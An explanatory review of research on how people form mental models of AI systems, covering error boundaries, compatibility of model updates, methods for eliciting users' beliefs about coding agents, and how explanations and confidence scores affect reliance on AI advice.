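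That may be true, but the payments could explain some of the result. In the last version, players who gave up on learning and computed everything lost only about a cent for each object outside the boundary, so they had little reason to keep trying. They also had little chance of learning that accepting was worthwhile. Over 100 objects outside the boundary, a player would expect Marvin to make 15 errors, give or take about four, and accepting would break even at 20. The game was too short to distinguish those two error rates with any confidence.

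The thesis compares versions by dividing each score by the best possible score. This adjusts for the lower maximum but doesn't make the comparison fair. In the last version, one mistaken acceptance inside the boundary cancels the gains from 13 good ones outside it, compared with about three when the errors are all on one side. Two players with the same habits would therefore get very different relative scores in the two versions. Keeping the scattered errors but reducing the 16-cent penalty could separate the two explanations.

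A doctor should also expect scattered errors from a real classifier. Bansal and colleagues give three reasons: a model may be kept simple and so miss unusual cases, the outcome may be partly unpredictable, or the user may not see the feature that explains the errors. Only the last has an easy remedy on the ward, since the nurse can tell the doctor about the medicines. Little later work examines which kinds of error people can learn. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), published seven years after the game, still describes comparisons of different error patterns as rare.

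### First impressions

The order in which people see a system's successes and failures affects what they learn. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI Systems*, asked people to check whether cooks in videos were following kitchen rules, with help from an AI system that recognised activities in the videos. Some people began with rules the system handled well, and others with rules it handled badly.

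People who saw the system's strengths first relied on it too much and made more errors. Those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors because they relied more on themselves, but they underestimated what the system could do. Even so, the first group had the more accurate picture of the system's abilities, so knowing what a system does well evidently doesn't stop people from trusting it with other things.

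First impressions can last because, according to Holstein and Satzger, people filter new information through the mental model they already have. A doctor who believes the classifier is excellent may treat its first mistake as a fluke, while a colleague who distrusts it may treat the same mistake as typical. A hospital would be wise to choose the first cases new staff see and to include some the classifier gets wrong.

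### People who couldn't say what the system got wrong

Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, studied people doing a real task, unlike the players in the assembly-line game, who only had to learn Marvin's errors. The task came from Stall Catchers, an online game in which volunteers help with Alzheimer's research by watching videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and deciding whether the blood in a marked vessel is flowing or has stalled. Inkpen and colleagues recruited 58 existing players. After working alone, each player classified 40 videos with an AI system's advice and saw the right answer after each one, then classified another 40 with advice but no answers.

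The simulated AI system classified 75% of the videos correctly in every group, but the kinds of mistakes it made differed between groups. In one group, half its mistakes were on flowing vessels and half were on stalled ones. In another, nine out of ten mistakes were stalled vessels that it labeled as flowing, and in the third, nine out of ten were flowing vessels that it labeled as stalled. At the end, the players said which type of vessel they thought it got wrong more often.

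| Actual mistakes | "More on stalled" | "Equal" | "More on flowing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half on each | 3 | 12 | 4 |
| Nine in ten on stalled vessels | 4 | 11 | 2 |
| Nine in ten on flowing vessels | 1 | 10 | 5 |

Just under two-thirds of each group answered "equal", regardless of how the system's errors were split. Of the 33 players whose system made one type of error more often than the other, nine identified which type. When Inkpen and colleagues asked the players whether they knew what types of errors the system was making, 72% said they didn't or were unsure. The question was simpler than any in the assembly-line game because the system could make only two types of error. But each player had seen only ten mistakes in the stage with answers, and had been busy watching blood vessels.

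The players' accuracy still rose with advice, from 66% to 73%. They also accepted bad advice less often when the system's mistakes were mostly false alarms (8% of videos) than when it mostly missed stalls (13%). Inkpen and colleagues explain this difference by the players' own abilities. Without advice, players recognised 75% of flowing vessels but only 57% of stalled ones. When the system wrongly called a flowing vessel stalled, players could often see the mistake without knowing that the system tended to make it.

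Players of middling skill benefited most from the system that raised false alarms, improving from 70% to 80%. Those with the other two systems gained about four points, which could be chance. The false-alarm group had only eight middling players, and across all skill levels the three systems didn't differ significantly. Still, if doctors are good at recognising patients who will be fine, a hospital might prefer a classifier that offers too many places to one that offers too few, even if the two are equally accurate.

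The players also rated the system higher after the stage without answers than after the earlier stage with them (3.32 versus 2.45 on a five-point scale), although it was right 75% of the time in both. They may have thought better of it once they stopped seeing its mistakes. A doctor who rarely hears how her patients got on could come to trust a classifier in the same way and feel that her trust came from experience.

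### Guessing what a language model can do

A player in the assembly-line game sees each kind of object many times. But someone who uses a large language model may ask it about contract law, then about a knitting pattern, and never ask about either again. She has to use the answers she has seen to guess how well it will answer new kinds of questions.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected about 19,000 examples, across 79 kinds of task, of how people revise their expectations after seeing whether a question was answered correctly. The revisions were regular enough for a program to predict, but language models often didn't succeed where people expected them to. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it.

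An invented example, using the payments from the assembly-line game, shows how this can happen. Suppose half of a user's questions look easy to her and half look hard, and she gives the model only the ones that look easy.

| | Easy-looking questions right | Hard-looking questions right | All questions right | Average earned per easy-looking question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 98% | 22% | 60% | 3.6 cents |
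| Stronger model | 92% | 68% | 80% | 2.4 cents |

The stronger model is right far more often overall, but she earns a third less with it. It improves on questions she still answers herself, and some of its errors are on questions she no longer checks.

People's guesses are reasonable when applied to other people. A colleague who can solve a differential equation can almost certainly add fractions, because people learn one before the other. A language model's abilities needn't come in that order, so a correct answer to a difficult question is weaker evidence about an easy one than it would be for a person. A silly mistake on an easy question can also lead users to conclude wrongly that the model can't be trusted with anything difficult. Vafa and colleagues tested models no newer than GPT-4, so their comparisons of particular models are out of date, but the problem will last as long as models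 make errors where people don't expect them.

A model's answers can also mislead users about how reliable it is. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that people who read a model's answer with its usual explanation tended to overestimate how likely the answer was to be right. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. Users who judge a model by how its answers read are therefore relying partly on something that has little to do with where it fails.

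### When a better version makes the team worse

What users learn this way may stop being true when the system changes. Suppose the hospital's classifier is correct for 95% of patients, and after a year the doctor has learned that she can trust it with elderly ones. The developer then replaces it with a version that is correct for 98% of patients but makes errors on elderly ones. The new version makes fewer than half as many mistakes, but they affect patients whose recommendations she no longer questions.

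This example comes from Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, and also appears in a shorter workshop version, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*. They borrow an idea from software engineering, where an update is backward compatible if older programs still work with it. An update to an AI system is compatible with one user's mental model if the new version is right in every case where the user trusted the system and the old version was right. Developers can't usually track what each user believes, so Bansal and colleagues also define a score that doesn't depend on the user. *Compatibility* is

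*C* = (cases that both versions get right) ÷ (cases that the old version gets right)

It is 1 if the new version introduces no new errors, and 0 if it is wrong about everything the old version got right.

In an example with 1,000 cases, the old version is right about 800 and the new version about 850. Both are right about 720, so compatibility is 720 ÷ 800 = 90%. The new version fixes 130 of the old errors and introduces 80 new ones. The table shows what four users would earn from these cases with the payments in the assembly-line game.

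| User | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Computes everything | $0 | $0 |
| Accepts everything | $0 | $10 |
| Knows the old boundary perfectly and keeps to it | $32 | $16 |
| Knows the boundary of whichever version is in use | $32 | $34 |

The third user still accepts the same 800 recommendations. Now 720 of them earn 4 cents each and 80 lose 16 cents each, for a total of $28.80 − $12.80 = $16. She gains nothing from the 130 corrected errors because she still computes those cases herself. The user who accepts everything gains $10 from the same update. So the update hurts the user who learned where the system failed, although she still earns more than the one who accepts everything.

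In the cases this user trusts, the new version is right with probability *C*, its compatibility with the old one, so she earns an average of 20*C* − 16 cents each time she accepts its answer. If *C* falls below 80%, that average is negative, and she would do better to ignore what she has learned and compute everything herself.

### The experiment, and some real classifiers

Bansal and colleagues tested this with the assembly-line game. Players worked through 150 objects, and Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% after the 75th. Some players got a compatible update, so if Marvin had been wrong about blue squares, for example, it might now be wrong only about small blue squares. For others, Marvin began to make errors on objects it had previously got right. For a third group, Marvin became more accurate but kept the same error boundary.

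Compatible updates raised the teams' scores. With the incompatible update, scores fell while players learned the new boundary, and the teams earned less than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin. That last comparison relies on an estimate, because no group played the second half without an update. Bansal explains in his thesis that the researchers extended the line from an earlier experiment and assumed that players had stopped improving by round 75. If players would still have been improving, the loss from the incompatible update was larger than the graph shows. The loss also depends on how long the game lasts, since players eventually adjusted to the new version.

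Bansal and colleagues then measured the compatibility of ordinary classifiers on three serious prediction tasks. For each task, they trained an old version on 200 examples and a new version on 5,000, using both logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, and a small neural network. The table gives each classifier's score before and after the update. The score is the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

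| Prediction | Logistic regression | Compatibility | Neural network | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a convict reoffend? | 0.68 → 0.72 | 72% | 0.59 → 0.73 | 53% |
| Will a borrower fail to repay? | 0.72 → 0.77 | 66% | 0.70 → 0.80 | 63% |
| Will a patient die in hospital? | 0.68 → 0.77 | 40% | 0.71 → 0.84 | 76% |

Every new version was better, but all had a compatibility below 80%. With the game's payments, a user who had learned the old boundary perfectly and kept to it would have lost money after all six updates. Real updates may disrupt users less, because few hospitals would deploy a classifier trained on 200 patients, and going from 200 examples to 5,000 changes a model far more than most updates would.

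### Penalising new errors

Ordinary training pays no attention to the previous version. It minimises a loss *L*, which for each training case is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the right answer. The loss is small when the classifier is confident and right and large when it is confident and wrong. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty, which they call *dissonance*:

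*L_c* = *L* + λ × *D*

*D* equals *L* for a case the old version got right and zero for a case it got wrong. The developer chooses λ (lambda) to set how much weight compatibility gets. If λ is 3, a mistake on a case the old version got right counts four times as much as the same mistake on a case it got wrong. Training therefore tends to leave the remaining errors where users already expect them.

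They also tried penalties that pushed the new version to imitate the old one's probabilities. These worked less well because the old version was less accurate and its probabilities were less trustworthy. One penalty also pushed the new version to copy the old one's mistakes.

A developer can vary λ to produce a range of new versions and choose among them. Compatibility rose at first with little loss of accuracy, but beyond a certain point each further gain reduced accuracy noticeably more. In the example with 1,000 cases, a developer might give up ten of the 850 right answers to raise the overlap from 720 to 780. A user who kept to the old boundary would then earn $28 instead of $16, while one who learned the new boundary would earn $33.60 instead of $34. The trade looks worthwhile unless the hospital can retrain its staff almost at once.

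A single compatibility figure can hide large differences between users. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, point out that an update that improves a system can hurt its performance for individual users. In the same example, suppose one doctor sees 200 of the 800 cases the old version got right. Because she works with elderly patients, those 200 include 60 of the 80 new errors. Compatibility is 90% overall, but 70% for her and about 97% for everyone else. If she keeps trusting the classifier as before, she goes from earning $8 on those cases to losing $4.

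The developer can also tell users what has changed, but Bansal lists several difficulties with relying on this. Updates may be too frequent for busy experts to keep retraining, a new version may differ from the old one in very many ways, and some differences may be impossible to describe in terms that people use. More simply, any hospital that keeps its old cases can run both versions on them before switching and show the doctors the cases that only the old version got right. That would also reveal whose patients the new errors affect.

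### Training the system for the person who uses it

If it can make sense to give up some accuracy for compatibility, the most accurate system may not be the best one for a team. Bansal and colleagues argue this in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2021), which is also a chapter of the thesis. They consider a person who either accepts the system's answer or solves the problem herself, and they train the system to maximise her expected reward.

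Say that a right decision is worth 1, a wrong one costs β, and solving the problem herself costs λ in effort and gives the right answer with probability *a*. (This λ is a different quantity from the one in the training penalty.) The comparison is the same as in deferral, except that the cost of her effort is divided by 1 + β, the difference in value between a right decision and a wrong one. If the system is right with probability *p*, she should accept its answer when

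*p* > *a* − λ ÷ (1 + β)

The assembly-line game is a special case of this formula. Computing always gives the right answer, so *a* is 1. A wrong acceptance loses four times what a right one earns, so β is 4. Computing forgoes the gain from a right answer, so λ is 1. The result is 1 − 1/5, the same 80% as before.

A system's accuracy on problems below this threshold doesn't affect the team, because the person solves those herself. Training can therefore sacrifice accuracy on those problems to improve it on problems above the threshold. For example, a team might have 100 objects, half round and half square, and two systems to choose from.

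| | Round objects right | Square objects right | Overall | User who knows when to accept | User who accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 85% | 85% | 85% | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| System B | 98% | 60% | 79% | $1.80 | −$0.20 |

System B is less accurate but earns the team more if the user accepts its answers only for round objects. A user who doesn't know to do this loses money with it. Bansal reports that, in a simple setting like this one, training that accounts for the user's mental model can give better team performance than the most accurate system does. Those results assume that the user accepts and rejects advice sensibly. The Stall Catchers players mostly couldn't tell which of two kinds of mistake a system was making, so it makes sense to check what users know before giving them System B.

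### How long the knowledge lasts

Whether an incompatible update is worthwhile depends on how long people use the new version. In the example with 1,000 cases, a user who keeps to the old boundary earns 1.6 cents less per case than before the update. Once she has learned the new boundary, she earns 0.2 cents more per case than before the update. She must then use the new version for eight times as long as she took to learn it before she is better off overall.

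Developers now replace leading AI models quickly. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of AI reasoning, published results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026 (*Claude Opus 5*). Reuters reported the launch of its successor, Opus 5.5, 60 days later, on 22 September (*Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*). A doctor who saw 20 patients a day would see 1,200 in that time. If she needed 200 of them to learn where the new model fails, she would lose $3.20 while learning and gain back $2.00 from the other 1,000 before the next version arrived.

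These calculations use the game's payments and assume a gain of only five percentage points. A new model may improve much more than that, or do useful work that the old one couldn't, and those benefits would outweigh a few weeks of confusion. A hospital's own classifier also probably won't change every two months. But if the hospital buys a tool built on a general language model, the supplier may change the model without changing how the screen looks, and the doctor would have no reason to relearn where the tool fails. The hospital could ask the supplier to announce each change and keep the old version available for a while, so that staff can compare the two before they depend on the new one.

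## How researchers find out what users believe about a system

A hospital has to find out what its doctors believe about the classifier before it can correct those beliefs. Researchers can misread even a user who has a clear mental model of the system, and the mistakes they make depend partly on how they ask.

A false belief about a coding agent (an AI agent that reads and changes a program's files) makes a good test case. Programmers use a tool called Git to record a project's history, and Git leaves out any files they name in a list called .gitignore. Files with passwords often go on the list so that nobody publishes them by accident. But the list doesn't by itself stop other programs from opening those files. In their workshop proposal, Sanchez and colleagues point out that a user who thinks a coding agent can't read the listed files may unknowingly send sensitive data to an outside company.

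### One false belief, seven methods

The proposal groups the usual methods into four families. Researchers can ask questions, in an interview or in writing. They can let people talk, by thinking aloud as they work or by "teaching back" the system to someone else. They can collect structured judgements, such as ratings or predictions of what the system will do. Or they can have people make something, such as a drawing or a sorted pile of cards. The methods assume different things about what a mental model is, so their results are hard to compare. The table lists possible assumptions, with invented examples of how a programmer's belief about .gitignore might show up.

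| Method | What it assumes a mental model is | What the programmer might say or do | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview or open question | Something people can put into words when asked | "It sees the whole project except what's in .gitignore" | Beliefs nobody asks about |
| Thinking aloud | The thoughts that guide people as they work | Saves a password and mutters, "That one's ignored, so it's fine" | Whatever seems too obvious to mention |
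| Teaching back | An explanation people could pass on | Tells a new colleague to list his passwords file "so the agent can't see it" | Gaps that she fills to make the explanation hang together |
| Predicting the next output | Whatever lets people anticipate the system | Predicts that an agent told to find every password will miss the listed file | Her reasons |
| Rating scale | An amount of understanding | Gives herself 6 out of 7 for "I know which files the agent can read" | The mistake itself |
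| Drawing | A picture of parts and connections | Draws the listed file outside a box labelled "what the agent sees" | Order and timing |
| Card sorting | A set of categories | Puts the listed file in the "can't read" pile | Categories she would have chosen herself |

A programmer who is asked "How does the agent work?" may answer that it reads the code and suggests changes, which is true but doesn't reveal a mistaken belief about which files it can read. Asking "Can it read files listed in .gitignore?" reveals the mistake, but only an interviewer who already suspects it would ask. A programmer who has never thought about the question may also make up an answer on the spot, which the interviewer will record as an existing belief.

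Asking users to predict what a system will do comes closest to testing what Norman thought a mental model was for, and a researcher can mark the predictions right or wrong. But users can make the same prediction for different reasons. One programmer might predict that an agent won't open a password file because the file is listed in .gitignore, and another because she thinks the agent refuses to handle passwords. Explaining how .gitignore works wouldn't correct the second programmer's belief. A language model may also behave differently from run to run, so it is often better to ask users how frequently it will open the file than whether it will.

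The general rating scale is the worst at detecting misconceptions, because a user who is confidently wrong gets the same score as one who is right. A more specific item, such as "The agent can read files listed in .gitignore", would distinguish the two, but the researcher has to know about the misconception beforehand to write it. It therefore makes sense to start with open methods to discover what people get wrong, then use closed questions to count how many get it wrong.

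In *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting*, Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues (2020) first had people think aloud while playing a word-guessing game with an AI partner, then ran a larger online study with a survey after the game. Players who won more often estimated the AI partner's abilities more accurately. Gero and colleagues also argue that describing such a system properly requires studying its behaviour as well as understanding the technology. For example, someone who knows exactly how language models work would still have to check whether a particular coding agent opens the listed files.

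### What a review of 88 studies found

Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026), in *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 88 studies that tried to elicit people's mental models of AI systems. Some studies evaluated how well people understood one particular system, while others looked for lay theories about a whole class of systems. The difference matters for .gitignore because a developer can build a coding agent that skips the listed files, so a programmer's belief about whether agents read those files could be true of one agent and false of another. A study of what people think about coding agents in general would have no single correct answer to compare that belief with.

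The review also found that the distinction between functional and structural models doesn't cover everything that researchers look for. Some studies assume that people understand AI by analogy or by thinking of it as a person. Four programmers might all predict that the agent won't open the password file, for four reasons:

- "It skips those files" (functional).
- "It works from a copy of the project that doesn't include them" (structural).
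- "It's like Git" (an analogy).
- "It knows they're private" (treating it as a person).

All four would get the same mark on a prediction test, but a warning that the agent isn't like Git would help only the programmer who relies on that analogy.

The third finding is that the kind of system and the habits of each research community influenced the choice of method more than theory did, especially in studies of predictive and explainable AI and of self-driving or driver-assistance vehicles. If studies of cars and studies of chatbots reach different conclusions about how well people understand machines, the difference may come partly from the methods.

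Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy derive nine practical guidelines meant to help researchers choose methods more deliberately and compare results more easily. A researcher studying .gitignore, for example, would first decide whether to find out what programmers believe, why they believe it, or how many would expose a password. Interviews are suited to finding out why, but 20 interviews are too few to reliably estimate the percentage who would expose a password.

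### Working backwards from people's guesses

Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, borrowed a method from educational testing called item response theory. Testers use it to estimate pupils' abilities and the difficulty of questions from exam results. Kelly and colleagues applied it to perceived ability and perceived difficulty, which they estimated from people's guesses about how a teammate had scored. If *a* is the teammate's perceived ability and *d* is how difficult the questions seem to be for that teammate, then

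θ = *a* − *d*

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−θ))

Here *p* is the perceived chance that the teammate answers a question correctly, and exp(−θ) means *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power −θ. With an ability of 1 and a difficulty of 0, θ is 1 and *p* is 73%. If the difficulty is 2, θ is −1 and *p* falls to 27%. On 12 questions, the person would guess a score of about 9 in the easier case and about 3 in the harder one, with some random variation.

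The researcher sees only the guesses and has to infer *a* and *d*. The researcher can't tell from one guess of 3 whether the person thinks the teammate is weak or the questions are hard, because only the difference between *a* and *d* affects the result. Guesses about many sets of questions help to separate the two, as does the model's assumption that a typical ability is zero.

In January 2023, Kelly and colleagues had 203 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk each answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, the workers guessed their own score and a teammate's. Half had a human teammate and half had an "AI system". The system was really a selection of language models chosen to be about as accurate as the human teammates on each topic. Two-thirds of the workers then saw the true scores.

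Workers who never saw the scores expected a human teammate to beat them by 0.8 points on average and an AI teammate to beat them by 3.0. Workers who saw the scores adjusted their expectations quickly over the first four to six sets, then slowly. After all 16 sets, they still rated the stronger AI teammates about 0.6 points above equally accurate people.

The workers did notice strengths and weaknesses. A model with a separate perceived ability for each topic predicted their guesses about AI teammates slightly better than a model with a single ability. It typically assigned a probability of about 18% to the worker's actual guess, compared with 16% for the simpler model and 8% for picking one of the 13 possible scores at random.

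But workers expected an AI teammate's skill on one topic to match its skill on others much more than they expected this of a person. After the first round with a weak AI teammate, they lowered their guesses on all four topics, even though they had been underestimating it on maths and video games. A doctor who reacts this way to the classifier's mistakes on heart failure would start to doubt its good advice about routine operations. This adds to what players learned in the assembly-line game, where all the errors were on one kind of task.

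Kelly and colleagues also conclude that people judge a human teammate by comparison with themselves, and an AI teammate more independently. This conclusion is less secure, because the independent model fitted guesses about the AI only slightly better than the comparative model among workers who saw the scores, and the comparative model fitted better among those who didn't. The experiment is also nearly four years old, and people have gained much more experience with chatbots since.

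The method works best for beliefs about skill. If the programmer guesses that the agent could read none of 12 listed files, the model can represent this only as low ability or high difficulty, even though she may think the agent is able to read them but isn't allowed to.

### What people say and what they do

How much people rely on a system depends on more than what they believe about it. Suppose a programmer knows that an agent can read her password file but leaves her passwords there because she has a deadline. Her colleague thinks the agent can't read such a file but keeps his passwords elsewhere because company rules require it. A researcher who inferred their beliefs from where they keep their passwords would be wrong about both. People who agree about how often a system is wrong may also disagree about when to follow it, as a doctor and a consultant on the same ward might.

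People can also act on knowledge they can't state. The Stall Catchers players often overruled false alarms without knowing that the system tended to raise them. Measuring beliefs and reliance separately is useful because mistaken beliefs and misplaced reliance can need different remedies. Information would help the colleague who is wrong about .gitignore, while the programmer with the deadline needs an easier way to move her password.

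What people say they want to know can also be hard to interpret. In *Building Appropriate Mental Models* (2025), Brachman, Kunde and colleagues had 24 employees of a large technology company look for information with an agentic chatbot. According to *Designing Agentic Systems with People in Mind* (2025), an article about the study, 16 wanted more detail about the system's logic, but only 11 of those 16 opened the details the system provided. The article concludes that such details must be easy to reach and fit into people's work. That may be right, but people may also say they want more information simply because a researcher has offered it.

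In describing the chatbot, 17 participants talked about search and 9 mentioned ideas such as large language models. The counts reflect what came to mind, so some of the 15 who didn't mention such ideas may well have known that the chatbot used a language model. Many judged its answers by simple features such as length, and they were highly confident in wrong answers. They also wanted to know how it found and prioritised its sources, which is a natural question for someone who pictures a search engine. Someone who pictures a language model might worry more about whether the answer matches the sources at all. A designer who supplies only what users ask for could therefore leave them with the mistaken idea that the chatbot works like a search engine.

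People may also express few concerns about a system because they have a simple mental model of it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, interviewed 21 people about chatbots that connect to other services. Participants had simpler mental models of "third-party" ecosystems, such as ChatGPT's, than of "first-party" ones, such as the one around Google's Gemini. They also trusted the third-party ecosystems more and had fewer concerns about them. An interviewer who hears no privacy concerns can't assume that the person has thought about where the data go.

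### Agents that work for hours

With a chatbot, a user can try a request, look at the answer and try again. If an agent works for hours or days, the user has to anticipate its mistakes before it starts. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) used this need to anticipate mistakes to study mental models through what people write. They asked 16 professionals, all early adopters of AI, to describe a long project twice, once for a human colleague and once for an AI system.

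The descriptions participants wrote for colleagues set a goal and left plenty of room to explore, while those for AI gave detailed instructions meant to prevent any deviation. One participant gave the AI system the same description as the colleague, plus a page of rules requiring it to report every day on what it had learned, where it was stuck and what it would do next, and to ask whenever it was uncertain. The participant assumed that the system would otherwise "steamroll right ahead".

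Petridis and colleagues infer from this that people see AI as a literal executor with vast knowledge but little judgement about what matters. Some differences between the descriptions have other explanations, though. Participants kept the human version short partly because a colleague's attention is limited and overloading people is impolite, reasons unrelated to what AI can understand. They may also have written long instructions for AI out of habit from using older models. Since nobody ran the instructions, the study shows what people expected from AI but not whether they were right.

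Omissions are even harder to interpret. A programmer who writes "don't open the files listed in .gitignore" evidently thinks the agent could open them. If she writes nothing, she may believe that it can't, or she may never have thought about it.

Participants wanted an AI system to question unclear goals and push back before starting work, as a colleague might, but they liked not having to motivate it or maintain a relationship with it. Interviewers would have missed this distinction if they had asked only whether participants wanted AI to be "more human."

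Long tasks also make predictions harder to collect, because there is no single next output. A user may think an agent gets 99% of its steps right and also that a 100-step job will probably come out right. If the errors are independent and the agent never corrects them, the chance of 100 correct steps is only 37%. Researchers should therefore ask about the whole job as well as the steps, and whether the user expects the agent to correct its own mistakes.

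Her beliefs may also change during the job, and the workshop proposal lists how to track such changes as an open question. A researcher could ask her at the start, and again every hour, which files the agent will open and when it will stop to ask for help, then compare her answers with a record of what it did. This would reveal the belief about .gitignore even if the agent read the file without her noticing. Asking the questions might also change the result, since a programmer who has to predict whether the agent will open her password file may move the password first.

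## What explanations and confidence scores do to one user's decisions

Once a hospital knows what its doctors misunderstand about the classifier, it can try to correct those misunderstandings on the screen that shows the classifier's recommendations. Designers mostly use three kinds of display. A *confidence score* is the system's estimate of how likely an answer is to be right, such as 82%. An *explanation* gives reasons for an answer, such as the test results that most influenced it. A *behaviour description* shows how often the system is right about a certain kind of case.

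### Information and persuasion

A display may give the doctor evidence that a particular recommendation is wrong. For example, the classifier might recommend against a place in the outpatient programme, and the explanation might list "no admissions in the past year" as the main reason. If the doctor knows that the patient spent a week in another hospital in March, she can see that the recommendation is based on a mistake.

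A display can also make her more careful with a class of patients. If a note on the screen gives the classifier's accuracy for kidney disease as 60%, she still doesn't know whether the classifier is wrong about a particular patient, but she has a reason to examine him more closely.

In both cases she becomes better at distinguishing right recommendations from wrong ones. But a display can also make every recommendation more convincing. On a yes-or-no question, let *a* be the share of recommendations that are right, *r* the share of right ones she accepts and *w* the share of wrong ones she accepts. The share of her final decisions that are right is then

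*a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *w*)

Here is an invented example with a classifier that is right for 80% of patients.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Final decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 70% | 50% | 66% |
| Display that exposes errors | 70% | 20% | 72% |
| Display that makes all advice more convincing | 80% | 60% | 72% |

Both displays improve her accuracy by six points, but with the convincing one she misses more of the classifier's errors than before. If a display only persuades, raising *r* and *w* by the same amount *d*, her accuracy changes by (2*a* − 1) × *d*. Her accuracy therefore improves if the system is right more than half the time and falls if it is right less than half the time.

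Researchers therefore need measures that separate the two effects. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 experiments and describe two measures that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switch to the right answer when their first answer was wrong and the system's was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often people keep their first answer when it was right and the system's was wrong. The knee radiologists scored 16% on relative AI reliance and 91% on relative self-reliance. An older approach counts every wrong answer that a person shares with the system as over-reliance, even if the person gave that answer before seeing any advice.

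### Highlighted words

By 2021, several experiments had found that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its answers. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in nearly all of these experiments the AI system alone was more accurate than the team. In one, people spotting deceptive hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the system's help, while the system alone was right 87% of the time. Any display that persuaded people to agree with the system more often would have raised their accuracy.

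Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI system were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The system got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions right. Some participants worked alone, some saw the system's answer with a confidence score, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that had most influenced the answer. For the LSAT questions, it was a short argument that one of the researchers had prepared. Each version had about 100 participants.

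People judging beer reviews were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the system's answer and confidence score, and 88% when they also saw the highlighted words. On all three tasks (beer reviews, book reviews and LSAT questions), the teams were more accurate than either people or the system alone, but adding explanations to the confidence score made no significant difference to accuracy. Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the system was right and, except on book reviews, less accurate when it was wrong. Book reviews may have differed because most of the system's mistakes there were easy for people to see.

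The confidence scores did carry useful information. The system made eight mistakes in each set of 50 reviews, seven of them among the 25 reviews on which it was least confident, so it was wrong on 28% of those reviews and 4% of the rest. Even so, someone who rejected every less confident answer would have gained only if she judged those reviews correctly more than 72% of the time.

This probably explains why accuracy didn't improve with another design, which highlighted evidence for both answers when confidence was low. People agreed with the system less often on those reviews, as Bansal and colleagues had intended, but they still had to work out the right answer themselves. When an expert chose the highlights, 70% of participants judging beer reviews called the AI system's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence score, but the first group was no more accurate.

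### Showing people the whole model

Highlighted words may reveal too little about how a system works. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) showed some participants a model's complete formula. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from the model, which added up weighted features, including $350,000 for each bathroom. Some saw the weights, while others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two or eight features, but the predictions shown were almost always the same.

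In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without weights. Everyone would have done better on average by adopting their model's predictions.

The last apartment in the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model's price was far too high because it added the same amount for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the weights had the information to notice this, yet their estimates stayed closer to the bad prediction than those of people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and more typical American prices, had the same result. So people can learn a model well enough to predict its output without getting better at noticing when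 it fails.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had overloaded people with information and distracted them from the apartment. Two further experiments support this. When participants estimated all the prices before they saw the model, those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When a message that contained no information about the model pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared.

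### Describing where the system is weak

Behaviour descriptions show users an AI system's error boundary, meaning where it succeeds and where it fails, without explaining its inner workings. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested them with 225 people on three tasks, which involved fake hotel reviews, satellite photographs and birds. Each person classified 30 items. The simulated AI system was correct on 19 of the 20 ordinary items, but on only two of five in one difficult group and one of five in another. In the bird task, for example, it confused two kinds of woodpecker. Some participants saw a warning on the ten difficult items that included the system's accuracy or error rate.

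The warning had the intended effect on the woodpeckers. People who saw only the system's answer did worse on them than people working alone, and the warning brought accuracy back up. In the fake-review task, the warnings didn't significantly improve accuracy on the difficult items. This is surprising because a review is either fake or genuine, so anyone who knew that the system was right on 20% of reviews with many exclamation marks could have chosen the opposite answer for those reviews and been right 80% of the time. Doing this for both difficult groups and accepting the system's other answers would have given 26 right answers out of 30, or 87%, but participants averaged less than the system's own 73%.

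The warnings also led people to rely more on the system for items without a warning, which Cabrera and colleagues hadn't expected. That was sensible in the experiment, where the system was right about 95% of those items. On the ward, it would be sensible only if the developer had found all the classifier's serious weaknesses, since a doctor can't tell whether a case has no warning because the classifier handles such cases well or because nobody tested it on them.

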